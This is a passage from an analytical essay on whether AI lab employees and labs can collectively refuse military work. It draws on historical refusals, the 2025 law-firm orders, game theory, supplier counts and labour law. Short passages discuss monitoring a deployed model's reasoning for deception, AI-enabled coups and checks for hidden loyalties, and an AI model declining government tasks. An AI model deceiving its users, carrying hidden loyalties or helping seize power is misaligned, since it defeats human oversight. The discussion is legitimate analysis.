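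An earlier public letter may have made resistance harder. More than a hundred professors had signed Croce's manifesto in 1925, and the government used the signatures to identify its critics. Levi missed out on a state science prize in 1931 partly because he had signed. Francesco Severi, a mathematician who had also signed, urged the government in 1929 to introduce an oath so that former opponents could prove their loyalty and put the episode behind them. Having signed the manifesto therefore gave some professors a reason to comply.

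Most of those who refused the oath were close to retirement, and the government paid their pensions. Edoardo Ruffini, the main exception, had to start a new career as a lawyer. In 1933 the government extended the oath to junior lecturers and made party membership a condition of new university posts. Signori argues that these defeats help explain why most professors stayed silent in 1938, when the universities expelled their Jewish colleagues. When the Norwegian leaders chose to fight over the first demand, they feared that giving in would weaken later resistance in this way.

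### Why two professions held and one did not

| | Norway | Netherlands | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who refused | At least two-thirds | About 97% | 1 to 2% |
| Shared plan | Same text, same day | Common advice, same day | None |
| Help for those punished | Money for families | Hiding places | Nothing organised |
| Replacements | Too few | Almost none | Few good ones |
| What the government needed | Willing teaching | Doctors at work | Signatures |

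Italy had few good replacements for its professors, so they can't have given in because they were easy to replace. Being hard to replace would have given them power only if many had refused together. A shared plan helped in the other two countries, but earlier refusals over at least a year had also let members of both professions learn whom they could trust. In terms of the cutoff model, in which people refuse only if the government seems weak enough, those smaller refusals had given each person better information about both colleagues and the government.

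The type of compliance each government demanded also mattered. Italy's government wanted to show that the universities had submitted, so a professor's signature on the oath was enough. He could then go back to his lectures and tell himself that the words meant nothing. Quisling needed Norwegian teachers to teach his doctrine every day, which a resentful teacher could easily fail to do. An AI company that signs an "any lawful use" term faces something like the Italian choice, because its executives can accept the words and hope that the worst uses never come. Its engineers are closer to the Norwegian teachers, because building the next model requires their continuing effort.

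These are only three cases, and they differ in ways that make it hard to isolate one cause. The Norwegians and the Dutch faced foreign invaders who might lose the war. Mussolini had governed Italy for nine years and faced no comparable threat, so Italian professors could reasonably expect to live under Fascism for the rest of their careers.

### What research on insiders finds

In a larger comparison in 2024, Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling studied how people inside institutions such as the civil service and the courts respond when elected governments erode democracy. When a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach to an institution, the institution moved towards democracy about 39 percent of the time. Campaigns that relied mainly on protest and pressure did worse than no campaign.

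The study also found that insiders succeeded 67 percent of the time when they withheld cooperation and 33 percent of the time when they protested verbally. Yet verbal or physical protest made up 57 percent of the 293 tactics recorded. This suggests that an engineer who stays at her company and refuses a particular task is more likely to change something than one who signs a letter.

The evidence is only suggestive, because insiders rarely change sides and the samples are small. Insiders may also withhold cooperation mainly when they already expect to win, and campaigners may turn to protest after quiet persuasion has failed. These patterns would make noncooperation and outreach look more effective than they are. Alex Turner tried quiet outreach by privately approaching Google's senior researchers, but Google signed anyway.

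### How far the comparison reaches AI labs

AI lab employees risk less than the Norwegian teachers did. The US government punished Anthropic as a company in 2026, and it did not arrest engineers for refusing military work. An employee who refuses risks her job, her unsold shares and perhaps her standing in the industry, while the teachers risked forced labour and death. Most insiders in Pinckney and Trilling's cases also risked their careers rather than prison, so that study is a closer guide to the labs than the wartime cases are.

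Lab employees face a smaller penalty than the Norwegian teachers did, which should make refusal easier, and they can organise openly instead of passing messages in matchboxes. The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter of February 2026 gave them a common text, but it didn't name a task to decline or a date for declining it. In Norway, posting the letter was itself the refusal, because each teacher who did so rejected membership in the Nazi-controlled teachers' union under her own name. Unlike a conditional pledge, the letter took effect without depending on anything else.

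In other respects, coordinated refusal is harder for lab employees than it was for Norway's teachers. Quisling had no other teachers to turn to, whereas the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals. Many lab employees also accept that an elected government may decide how to defend the country, so fewer of them will see a colleague who cooperates as a traitor.

Harsh punishment also brought the teachers public support. Schoolchildren gathered to sing at stations on one journey, and on a later one farmers came to the stations with milk as the prison train travelled north. Holmboe thought that in many ways the enemy had organised the teachers' victory. A dismissed engineer is unlikely to get such support, and a company that quietly moves an objecting engineer to another project gives the public nothing comparable to respond to.

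## How can a government split a group of refusers?

Quisling arrested hundreds of teachers, and the shared punishment united them. A government can often weaken a refusal more effectively by treating refusers differently from one another, so that one has a private reason to comply and each of the others expects to be alone in refusing. Economists call this divide and conquer, and developed much of the theory by studying monopolists and their customers.

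### Buying one lab

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopolist that asks its 100 customers to promise not to buy from any competitor. A competitor needs at least 15 customers to survive, so the monopolist needs only 86 signatures. A customer who expects the others to sign expects no competitor to appear, so she loses nothing by signing. All 100 may therefore sign for almost no payment, although they would all have gained from competition.

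The monopolist relies on each customer expecting the others to sign. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies the general case, in which one party makes deals with many others and each deal affects those who have not signed. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal 2003) examines what changes if that party cannot count on the others to settle on the outcome it prefers, or has to offer them all the same contract.

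In the two-lab game, the government pays nothing if each lab already expects the other to comply. To be certain of compliance, it can publicly offer Lab A a bonus of 3.1 for complying.

| Lab A's payoff | Lab B refuses | Lab B complies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3 | −4 |
| A complies and takes the bonus | 3.1 | 3.1 |

If the government offers Lab A a bonus of 3.1, Lab A complies whatever it expects Lab B to do. Lab B can work this out, so it knows that it would be refusing alone and would lose 4, and it complies without a bonus. Giving both labs the same bonus would cost the government 6.2.

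A government can pay labs to give in one at a time, because each lab that gives in lowers the payment needed for the next. Suppose a lab that refuses gets 3 if all three labs refuse, 1 if two do, and −4 if it refuses alone, while a lab that gives in gets 0 before any payment. The government pays the first lab just over 3 and the second just over 1, and the third gives in unpaid. The total is a little over 4, compared with just over 9 if the government paid every lab as much as the first. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan finds that the best scheme has the same structure in a large class of games: it ranks the agents, then makes accepting the clear choice for each in turn.

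An employer can split the twenty engineers with retention bonuses. The project needs only eight of them, so if eight accept bonuses worth slightly more than 3 each, the other twelve can't stop it. Turner feared this at Google.

The method has limits. In *Naked Exclusion*, a reply to critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stress that excluding competitors normally costs a monopolist too much and pays only under certain conditions, such as when a competitor cannot operate below a minimum scale. The equivalent for refusers is the minimum number needed for a refusal to succeed. If one lab had a model that nobody could replace, it could refuse successfully on its own, and the government would have to meet all of its terms.

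### Deadlines, secrecy, bluffs and examples

A government can use a deadline to avoid choosing which lab to reward. Suppose it promises a payoff of 3.1 to whichever lab signs first. If the rival refuses, a lab that signs gets 3.1, which beats the 3 it would get by refusing too. If the rival signs, a lab that holds out loses 4. Both labs therefore sign, and the government has to reward only one. Even without a prize, a short deadline, such as the three days Anthropic had, leaves refusers little time to check on one another or gather enough signatures for a conditional pledge.

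Approaching the labs one at a time can cost the government even less, as the economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed for the monopolist in 2000. Suppose the government goes to Lab A first and offers nothing. Lab A expects that if it refuses, the government will pay Lab B just over 3 to comply, leaving Lab A with −4. So Lab A complies, and then so does Lab B. The government pays neither lab, because the prospect of a payment to Lab B is enough to make Lab A comply. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) supports this with an experiment in which sellers who approached buyers in sequence shut out competitors significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once. Anthropic refused anyway, presumably because it valued its two limits more than these payoffs assume, and the department had OpenAI's agreement within hours.

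A secret bonus to Lab A does not move Lab B, because Lab B gives in for nothing only if it knows that Lab A has taken the money. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees the offers, but not when offers are private and an agent who receives an unexpected one does not change its guess about the others'. Secret talks can still work by creating uncertainty. A lab that knows its rival is negotiating, but not on what terms, may come to think the probability that the rival will refuse is below the 4/7 threshold. In that case the government does not need to pay anyone.

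An official can lower a lab's estimate that its rival will refuse by saying that the rival has already agreed. Suppose Lab A thinks Lab B is 70 percent likely to refuse, which is enough for Lab A to refuse too. Lab A also thinks the official would certainly announce a real agreement and would have a 50 percent chance of announcing a false one if Lab B refused. In 100 such situations, Lab A would hear 30 true announcements and 35 false ones. After hearing an announcement, it would therefore think Lab B had a 35/65, or 54 percent, chance of refusing. If that is too low for Lab A to refuse, it complies, even though it thinks the announcement is more likely false than true. If Lab A were sure that the official would announce an agreement whether or not Lab B had agreed, it would ignore the announcement and keep its estimate at 70 percent.

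A government can also threaten instead of paying. If it can credibly threaten Lab A with a loss of 3.1 even when both labs refuse, Lab A does better to comply, and the government never has to carry out the threat. If Lab A refuses anyway, the government has to punish it or lose credibility with everyone else. Punishing one refuser can be worthwhile even if that refuser never yields, because other potential refusers see the punishment and expect a larger loss if they refuse.

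### The law firms, 2025

In March and April 2025, President Trump made examples of five large US law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him, issuing an executive order against each. *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Howell, 2025) describes the first order. It suspended the security clearances of everyone at Perkins Coie, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and barred agencies from hiring them without a waiver. It also required government contractors to disclose any business with the firm and told agencies to try to end contracts for which the contractor had hired the firm.

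| Firm | Order against it | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | Sued 11 March | Won 2 May |
| Paul Weiss | 14 March | Settled 20 March | $40 million of free legal work |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | Sued 28 March | Won 23 May |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | Sued 28 March | Won 27 May |
| Skadden | None | Settled 28 March | $100 million |
| Willkie Farr & Gallagher | None | Settled 1 April | $100 million |
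| Milbank | None | Settled 2 April | $100 million |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | Sued 11 April | Won 27 June |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher | None | Settled 11 April | $125 million each |
| Cadwalader | None | Settled 11 April | $100 million |

The settling firms promised $940 million in free work for causes that the administration supported, and several also gave up diversity policies. Eight of the nine had received no order, while four of the five firms that had received one sued. A firm already under an order could ask a court to lift it, while a firm still expecting one could avoid it by settling. Firms that settled later also got worse terms, as the theory predicts, though the firms differ in size and Paul Weiss made other concessions.

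The law firms split largely because each feared that rivals would take its clients and partners. All fifteen of Perkins Coie's largest clients, which supplied almost a quarter of its revenue, had federal contracts or subcontracts. On the day of the order, one client ended the firm's work before an agency. The next day, a contractor that the firm had represented for 35 years hired other lawyers for two matters. Such clients could move to an equally capable firm within days, and partners could follow them. Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, told his staff that the firm could not have survived a long dispute. He had hoped that other firms would support it, but some had tried to take its clients and lawyers instead. In the terms of the two-lab game, rivals gained enough from a refuser's exclusion to turn a coordination problem into something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

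More than 500 firms signed a joint brief for Perkins Coie in early April, but few of the largest did. A week later, five more firms settled in one day. The list of signatories may have discouraged the biggest firms as much as it encouraged the small ones, because anyone could see which competitors had not signed. When the government appealed, law firms filed another joint brief, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026).

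Junior lawyers also tried to keep their firms from giving in. Rachel Cohen, an associate at Skadden, organised an open letter that more than 1,500 associates signed. She also sent her firm a resignation that would take effect unless it stood up to the administration. Skadden locked her out of its systems the same day and settled a week later. Her resignation did not depend on how many colleagues would join her, so the firm risked losing only one associate.

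All four firms that sued won. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the orders as aimed at firms that "did not bow" to the administration's political orthodoxy. The government argues that courts cannot tell a president what to say, how to handle security clearances or whether to have agencies investigate racial discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reports that the firms' appeal briefs pointed to the Paul Weiss deal. The deal hurts the government's case, since it is hard to see how a promise of free legal work could remove a danger to national security.

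On 2 March 2026, the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals over the law firm executive orders, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). A panel that included Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority against Anthropic, heard the argument on 14 May (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*). No ruling appears to have followed.

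The firms that settled were still at risk. Howell noted that the published terms seemed "only to forestall, rather than eliminate" the threat. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms that had settled, along with the four that had sued, over their dealings with the president's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the settlements. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that some of the nine feared a new executive order if they resisted. Masnick is a fierce critic of these firms, but he concedes that another legal commentator, David Lat, thought only weeks earlier that they had not fared badly. Some clients, reportedly including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, had meanwhile moved work to firms that fought, though no firm could have counted on this in March 2025.

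### How far AI labs are like law firms

A few rival AI labs sell close substitutes, as the largest law firms do, and many of their customers are also government contractors. The supply chain risk designation put pressure on Anthropic through those contractors, much as the Perkins Coie order had put pressure on that firm. In both disputes the government publicly punished one company while privately negotiating with its rivals.

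A law firm that refuses is better placed than an AI lab, however, for two reasons. First, the government was not the firm's main customer, so a judge who struck down the order could restore most of what the firm had lost. Judge Lin could lift Anthropic's punishment but could not give it back its contract. Second, people who want to sue the administration need only one willing firm, whereas keeping AI out of mass surveillance requires every capable lab to refuse. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms, which are less afraid of retribution, have taken on an outsize share of the cases against the administration.

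### What could hold a group together

Labs can make it more expensive for the government to split them. The two-lab game shows by how much, assuming the government makes its offers publicly and to both labs at once.

| Arrangement between the labs | What the government must pay to be sure that both comply |
|---|---|
| None | Just over 3 |
| None, and a lab that complies alone takes 2 in business from its rival | Just over 1 |
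| As above, but each lab promises not to take the other's business | Just over 3 |
| A legal fund covers 3 of the 4 that a lone refuser loses | Just over 3 |
| Neither lab accepts terms unless the other can have them too | Just over 6 |
| A lab that complies alone pays the other 4 | Just over 7 |

In the last row, the labs back a mutual-defence promise with money. A lab that gives in loses the 3 from refusing together and owes its rival 4, so the government has to offer it more than 7. The rival no longer fears refusing alone because it would be fully compensated. Without money, the promise isn't binding, and the government can still buy one lab for 3 and leave the other undefended. Real compensation would be enormous, since Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026. A contract in which competitors penalise one another for serving a customer would also look like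 an illegal boycott to a competition lawyer.

A shared legal fund protects a group against splitting less than it seems to. Like the engineers' defence fund, it makes each lab readier to refuse when nobody has a bonus. But the government can still win over the first lab with a bonus of 3, and the second still loses 1 by refusing alone, so it gives in without a bonus. The fund protects the pair only if a lone refuser gains by refusing. Legal help can still matter a lot, since four court victories in a row must have changed how other firms judged the danger. Joint lawsuits also raise fewer competition problems than joint refusals to deal. The American Bar Association has sued on behalf of its members, so no single firm has to put its name forward. The government has tried to weaken that shared defence. Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case* reports that the Justice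 Department wants to disqualify the association's lawyers, Susman Godfrey, because they might have to testify.

A public rule against separate talks would make bluffing harder, because a lab that met officials alone would be breaking its word. But the openness can also help the government, since a publicly announced deal with one lab is what persuades the other to give in. A rule that neither lab will take an offer closed to the other is stronger, because the government must then make any offer to both. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), an experiment based on the monopolist's game, found that letting buyers talk to one another made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely when the seller could discriminate. Altman asked the department to offer every lab OpenAI's terms, but only after he had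 agreed to them, when OpenAI could no longer bargain by refusing. Two labs that settled such a rule between themselves would be agreeing on the terms they accept from a customer, which is highly suspect under competition law. A single lab that announced the rule as its own policy would face less legal risk.

The second and third rows show how much a rival's customers matter. If a lab that complies alone can expect to win 2 in new business, that business covers most of its price and the government only has to add 1. Promising to leave a refuser's customers alone would remove this gain. But a promise between competitors not to pursue one another's customers or hire one another's staff clearly violates competition law. Google and Apple were among six companies that settled a Justice Department case in 2010 over promises not to cold-call each other's employees. A ban on hiring would also hurt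 the engineers by reducing the outside options that make a threat to resign believable.

Customers and job applicants can reduce a lab's gain from complying without any agreement between competitors. Cohen and the law professor Kevin Cope called the law firms' position a prisoner's dilemma, and urged students to change the payoffs by refusing to work for firms that had settled. The clients who moved their work to the firms that sued also changed the payoffs, whatever their motives. Some ChatGPT users left over OpenAI's deal in 2026, which slightly reduced the company's gain from signing. Such losses could hold a coalition together only if a lab's executives expected them before signing and could weigh them against a government contract whose value they already know.

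## Does a refusal stop the supply, or only change the supplier?

The effect of a refusal depends mostly on who else can do the work. Even a group that holds together may change nothing if the government can buy from somebody outside it. Anthropic kept its refusal through every threat in February 2026, and the Pentagon had OpenAI's agreement the same day.

### How many suppliers have to refuse

Suppose *n* suppliers could each meet the government's demand, and each independently refuses with probability *q*. The supply stops only if all of them refuse, which has probability *q*ⁿ.

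| Chance that each supplier refuses | One supplier | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

One lab's refusal stops the supply only if all its rivals refuse too. If each rival is 80 percent likely to refuse, that happens 80 percent of the time with one rival and 21 percent of the time with seven. With eight suppliers, each has to be about 92 percent likely to refuse for there to be an even chance of stopping the supply.

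*n* counts only suppliers good enough for the task. Dozens of firms sell chatbots, but if the government needs a model that can find flaws in enemy software, and one lab's model is far better at this than the rest, *n* is 1 and that lab can stop the supply alone. The same is true of a system that only its maker can keep running. Where any competent model will do, the supply stops only if nearly every supplier refuses.

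Labs don't decide independently whether to refuse. Suppose half of all government demands alarm the whole industry, so that each lab refuses with probability 95 percent, and the other half alarm few people, so that each refuses with probability 25 percent. Each lab then refuses 60 percent of demands on average. Four labs deciding independently at that rate would all refuse 13 percent of the time, but these four all refuse 41 percent of the time because they tend to refuse the same demands. A joint letter that got labs to move together could therefore help even if it left each lab's average willingness to refuse unchanged. But each refusal leaves more business for whoever complies, so the last lab faces the greatest temptation. The supply never stops if the last lab always sells once its rivals have refused.

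### How the Pentagon added suppliers

The military briefly had only one AI lab supplying models for classified work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, while ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok ran only on unclassified ones.

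Officials had started to worry about a refusal before Anthropic refused anything. After the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the under secretary who later negotiated with the company, told a podcast that he had imagined the software refusing in the middle of the next operation and had gone straight to Hegseth, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's question led the department to look for alternatives.

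Finding replacements took months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The switch is quick only if the department has already connected the rival model to the network, which Michael said took a lot of work. In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), he vowed that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model".

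By mid-March the department had deployed OpenAI's models, and Gemini was next. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic* (2026), Michael called the four leading models largely interchangeable in practice, though he granted that Claude was particularly good at coding. In the spring the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives preventing "AI vendor lock" as an aim. The agreements cover networks for secret material and for more tightly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). On 31 August Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on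 GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that the work on Maven, the targeting system that Palantir took over after Google left, had moved months earlier. In early March, the department's chief information officer had allowed 180 days for the move, so the remaining work was more than a week late.

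Fewer than eight of the signatories are alternatives to Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle largely rent out computing power on which customers run other companies' models, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. An Oracle executive, quoted in Defense One, told Nextgov/FCW that the Pentagon wants to "replace Anthropic with four model providers". For the most capable models, *n* is therefore probably three or four. If three labs were each independently 90 percent likely to refuse, there would be a 73 percent chance that all three did. A coalition of OpenAI, Google and xAI could therefore in principle have mattered a great deal, but all three accepted the Pentagon's terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner concedes that xAI would have handed over its models even if Google had refused, but he still thinks a refusal by Google might have drawn OpenAI and Anthropic into a coalition and made the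 rest of the industry less meek.

It is hard to tell how much the department lost by the change. Michael told reporters that soldiers who use Maven like the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and find Grok faster than both, but he led the break with Anthropic and has a strong incentive to say this. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home gets as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, not the models. Those features include the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

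Anthropic's refusal seems to have disrupted the department for several months, after which the department was much harder to cut off. If each supplier is independently 80 percent likely to refuse, going from one supplier to three cuts the chance of stopping the supply from 80 to 51 percent. Michael says relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, so the department might have diversified anyway, though probably not in six months.

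The exception is a lab with something nobody else has. In the spring, while the department was excluding Anthropic, the government drafted policies that would let agencies use the company's Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Defense One reported that the Pentagon was interested too. A lead like this gives a lab bargaining power, but not for long. Michael said that the leader in this industry changes every month, and perhaps every week.

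Open-weight models reduce a refusal's effect further. Their developers publish the trained parameters, called weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them without the developer's cooperation. A licence can forbid military use but cannot physically prevent it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama for intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited this. Of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia have published open-weight models, and Reflection, a start-up, announced in 2025 that it would build them. The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, so the Pentagon would probably not choose them for its hardest tasks. For sorting documents or labelling images, an older American model may be good enough, and the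 Pentagon could keep using it whichever labs refused to work with it.

### What staff can withhold after delivery

A model that the government already runs keeps working when its maker objects. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command was using Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Amodei later told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

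But the Pentagon buys more than a finished model. The Intercept sued for the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 and obtained more than 400 pages. All four companies agreed to "iterative refinement" of their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. They also promised simulated exercises, risk forecasts, and briefings on how well their models perform and what future ones may do. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and brief the labs on its missions. Later versions of the contracts added further work, but the government blacked out the description of it.

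OpenAI's amendment of 27 February also provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which direct operations in the field. Its section on "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

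Staff could therefore withhold new versions, tuning for military tasks, fixes, and help with using the system. New versions probably matter most. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that part of the argument at the May appeals court hearing in Anthropic's case concerned the models the department would need three months later, which would be "totally different from the AI of today". Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. So if staff stopped work, the installed model would stay as it was while rivals' models improved. The department would notice within months, not days, and could arrange a replacement in that time.

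Tuning gives staff a more specific choice. One contract document describes "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the document was an early draft. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version, then reversed this after the reporters contacted OpenAI. The final text remains secret. Even if the document was only a draft, somebody at the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's staff to train a model to turn down fewer requests. An engineer can decline that task without leaving the company, and a manager can't easily disguise it as something else.

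How much day-to-day help a system needs depends on where it runs. OpenAI's security-cleared staff are involved in its cloud deployment, so they could quickly disrupt the service by stopping work. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside a sealed military data centre, a setup that would need far less help from its engineers.

Turner worries that a sealed military system will have nobody trained to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is deceiving its users. The people best qualified to do this are lab employees, so if they refuse any involvement in the deployment, the military may run the same model with less supervision.

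### Which employees hold leverage

In the earlier example, a project needed eight of the twenty engineers who could do it, so stopping it took thirteen refusals. In general, if a job needs *k* of the *N* people who can do it, stopping it takes *N* − *k* + 1 refusals. This formula explains much of the disagreement between organisers who try to win over a few senior researchers and those who want a mass movement.

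Turner judged that sit-ins, strikes and even a mass resignation of engineers would fail at Google. He thought executives had probably prepared for the usual tactics, and they had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement. He thought ten hard-to-replace people could do more than a hundred research engineers. For example, if a project needs eight leaders and only ten people can lead it, three refusals stop it, while a hundred refusals wouldn't slow a job that needs five hundred engineers if a thousand can do it.

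The same reasoning counts against relying on one person. Suppose each of the ten leaders would refuse with probability 20 percent. A plan that depends on one particular leader works at most 20 percent of the time, while one that needs any three of the ten works 32 percent of the time, even if they decide independently. Turner's plan depended on Jeff Dean alone, so Dean's reluctance could end the campaign.

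Senior people also tend to have the most to lose inside the company, such as unvested shares and influence over other decisions, but they could leave most easily because they can find work anywhere. Turner's theory has not been properly tested, because nobody outside Google knows whether Dean ever threatened to leave.

The 1,200 employees of DeepMind's London office will soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. The organisers want a right to decline projects on ethical grounds, especially work that helps armies automate killing. Management argues that staff may bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers took inspiration from the Serbian student movement, which deliberately had no leaders. A movement without leaders gives management nobody to buy off or dismiss.

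The organisers think their whole office is hard to replace. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, its personnel managers worry about people leaving, and the technology changes so fast that a model may be obsolete before a new recruit has learned to work on it. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, says the labs "cannot afford strikes" because systems like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. This applies more to commercial products, which serve millions of paying customers every day, than to a copy running in a sealed military data centre. A strike could therefore hurt Google badly with no noticeable effect on the Pentagon, and Google would then have to decide whether the contract was worth the trouble.

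*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that AI workers have won past disputes because their skills are scarce and they share a culture. Turner relied on scarcity. A union relies on both, and it can protect people who are not individually scarce. Liguori was not a star in Turner's sense, but after she published DeepMind's employment contract, which included a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, the company began looking at changing it. Publicity got her a concession that was easy for Google to make, but it has not got anyone a military contract cancelled since 2018.

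Mass action is weakest when the work needs few people and many could do it. OpenAI has roughly 10,000 employees. If 99 percent of them refused to work inside the military, about a hundred would remain, which is probably enough to do the work. Security clearances narrow the pool, though, because they take a long time to get. If thirty engineers have clearance and the work needs twenty, eleven refusals would stop it until the company could clear more people. These engineers may be otherwise ordinary, so an organiser looking only for famous researchers could overlook them. They have also agreed to classified work, so they are probably less inclined to refuse than their colleagues.

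### What automation changes

AI that does part of the engineers' work reduces *k*, the number of people a project needs. Suppose *k* halves every year while the same twenty engineers remain able to do the work.

| Year | Engineers needed | Refusals that stop the project | Share of the twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 13 | 65% |
| One year on | 4 | 17 | 85% |
| Two years on | 2 | 19 | 95% |
| Three years on | 1 | 20 | 100% |
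| Full automation | 0 | No number is enough | |

The pace is invented, but the direction is realistic. A project can come to need far fewer people even if people still take part in all of it. An engineer who steers a hundred AI-written code changes a week contributes to each of them, but she may have replaced several colleagues who used to write the code by hand.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group can act without them, and their refusal is no longer a check. A coup is a much graver matter than a procurement dispute, but the mechanism is the same. The Norwegian teachers, for example, defeated Quisling because he could not run schools without them.

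One answer is to have the AI systems refuse. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build models that will not help with a coup and to check them for hidden loyalties. Anthropic already trains Claude on principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. The D.C. Circuit described these principles in its ruling but upheld the company's exclusion, partly because Claude had declined some government tasks. The request for "minimal refusal rates" also suggests that a government that objects to refusals by employees is likely to object to refusals by AI systems. Retraining a model is also easier than persuading a thousand engineers.

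DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that employees should unionise now, before companies can say that automation makes researchers replaceable as well. This is a good argument against waiting, but a weaker argument that employees will win, because an employer that expects to have less need to persuade its staff next year can make promises now and drop them later. Google dropped its weapons ban after less than seven years, and automation played no part in that.

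Automation may also weaken some employees' leverage faster than others'. If AI lets ordinary engineers do what only a few experts could do before, the number of people able to do the work (*N*) rises while the number needed (*k*) falls, and refusals become nearly useless. If running the automated systems takes rare skill, *N* may shrink as well. If four people could direct the work and three were needed, two refusals would stop it. Turner's few hard-to-replace people would then matter more than before, at least until the systems no longer needed directing. Nobody has good evidence yet about which is happening inside the labs.

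Employees who think their leverage will shrink have the most to gain from concessions that management can't easily take back. A signed agreement with a union, a published contract, or a law that Congress passes while the labs still need their staff would be harder to undo than a policy on a website. But a union agreement at one lab binds only that lab, and the Pentagon can now turn to several others.

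## Which kinds of collective refusal does the law protect?

Employees who want concessions that management can't easily take back have to press for them, and an American employer can fire them for doing so unless a statute forbids it. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so although Judge Lin could use it to protect Anthropic from the Pentagon, it doesn't stop Google from firing an engineer.

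American law often gives more protection to engineers who all walk out than to engineers who stay on the job and decline one task, even though a walkout is the more forceful act.

### Signing a letter

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, a right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union men who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

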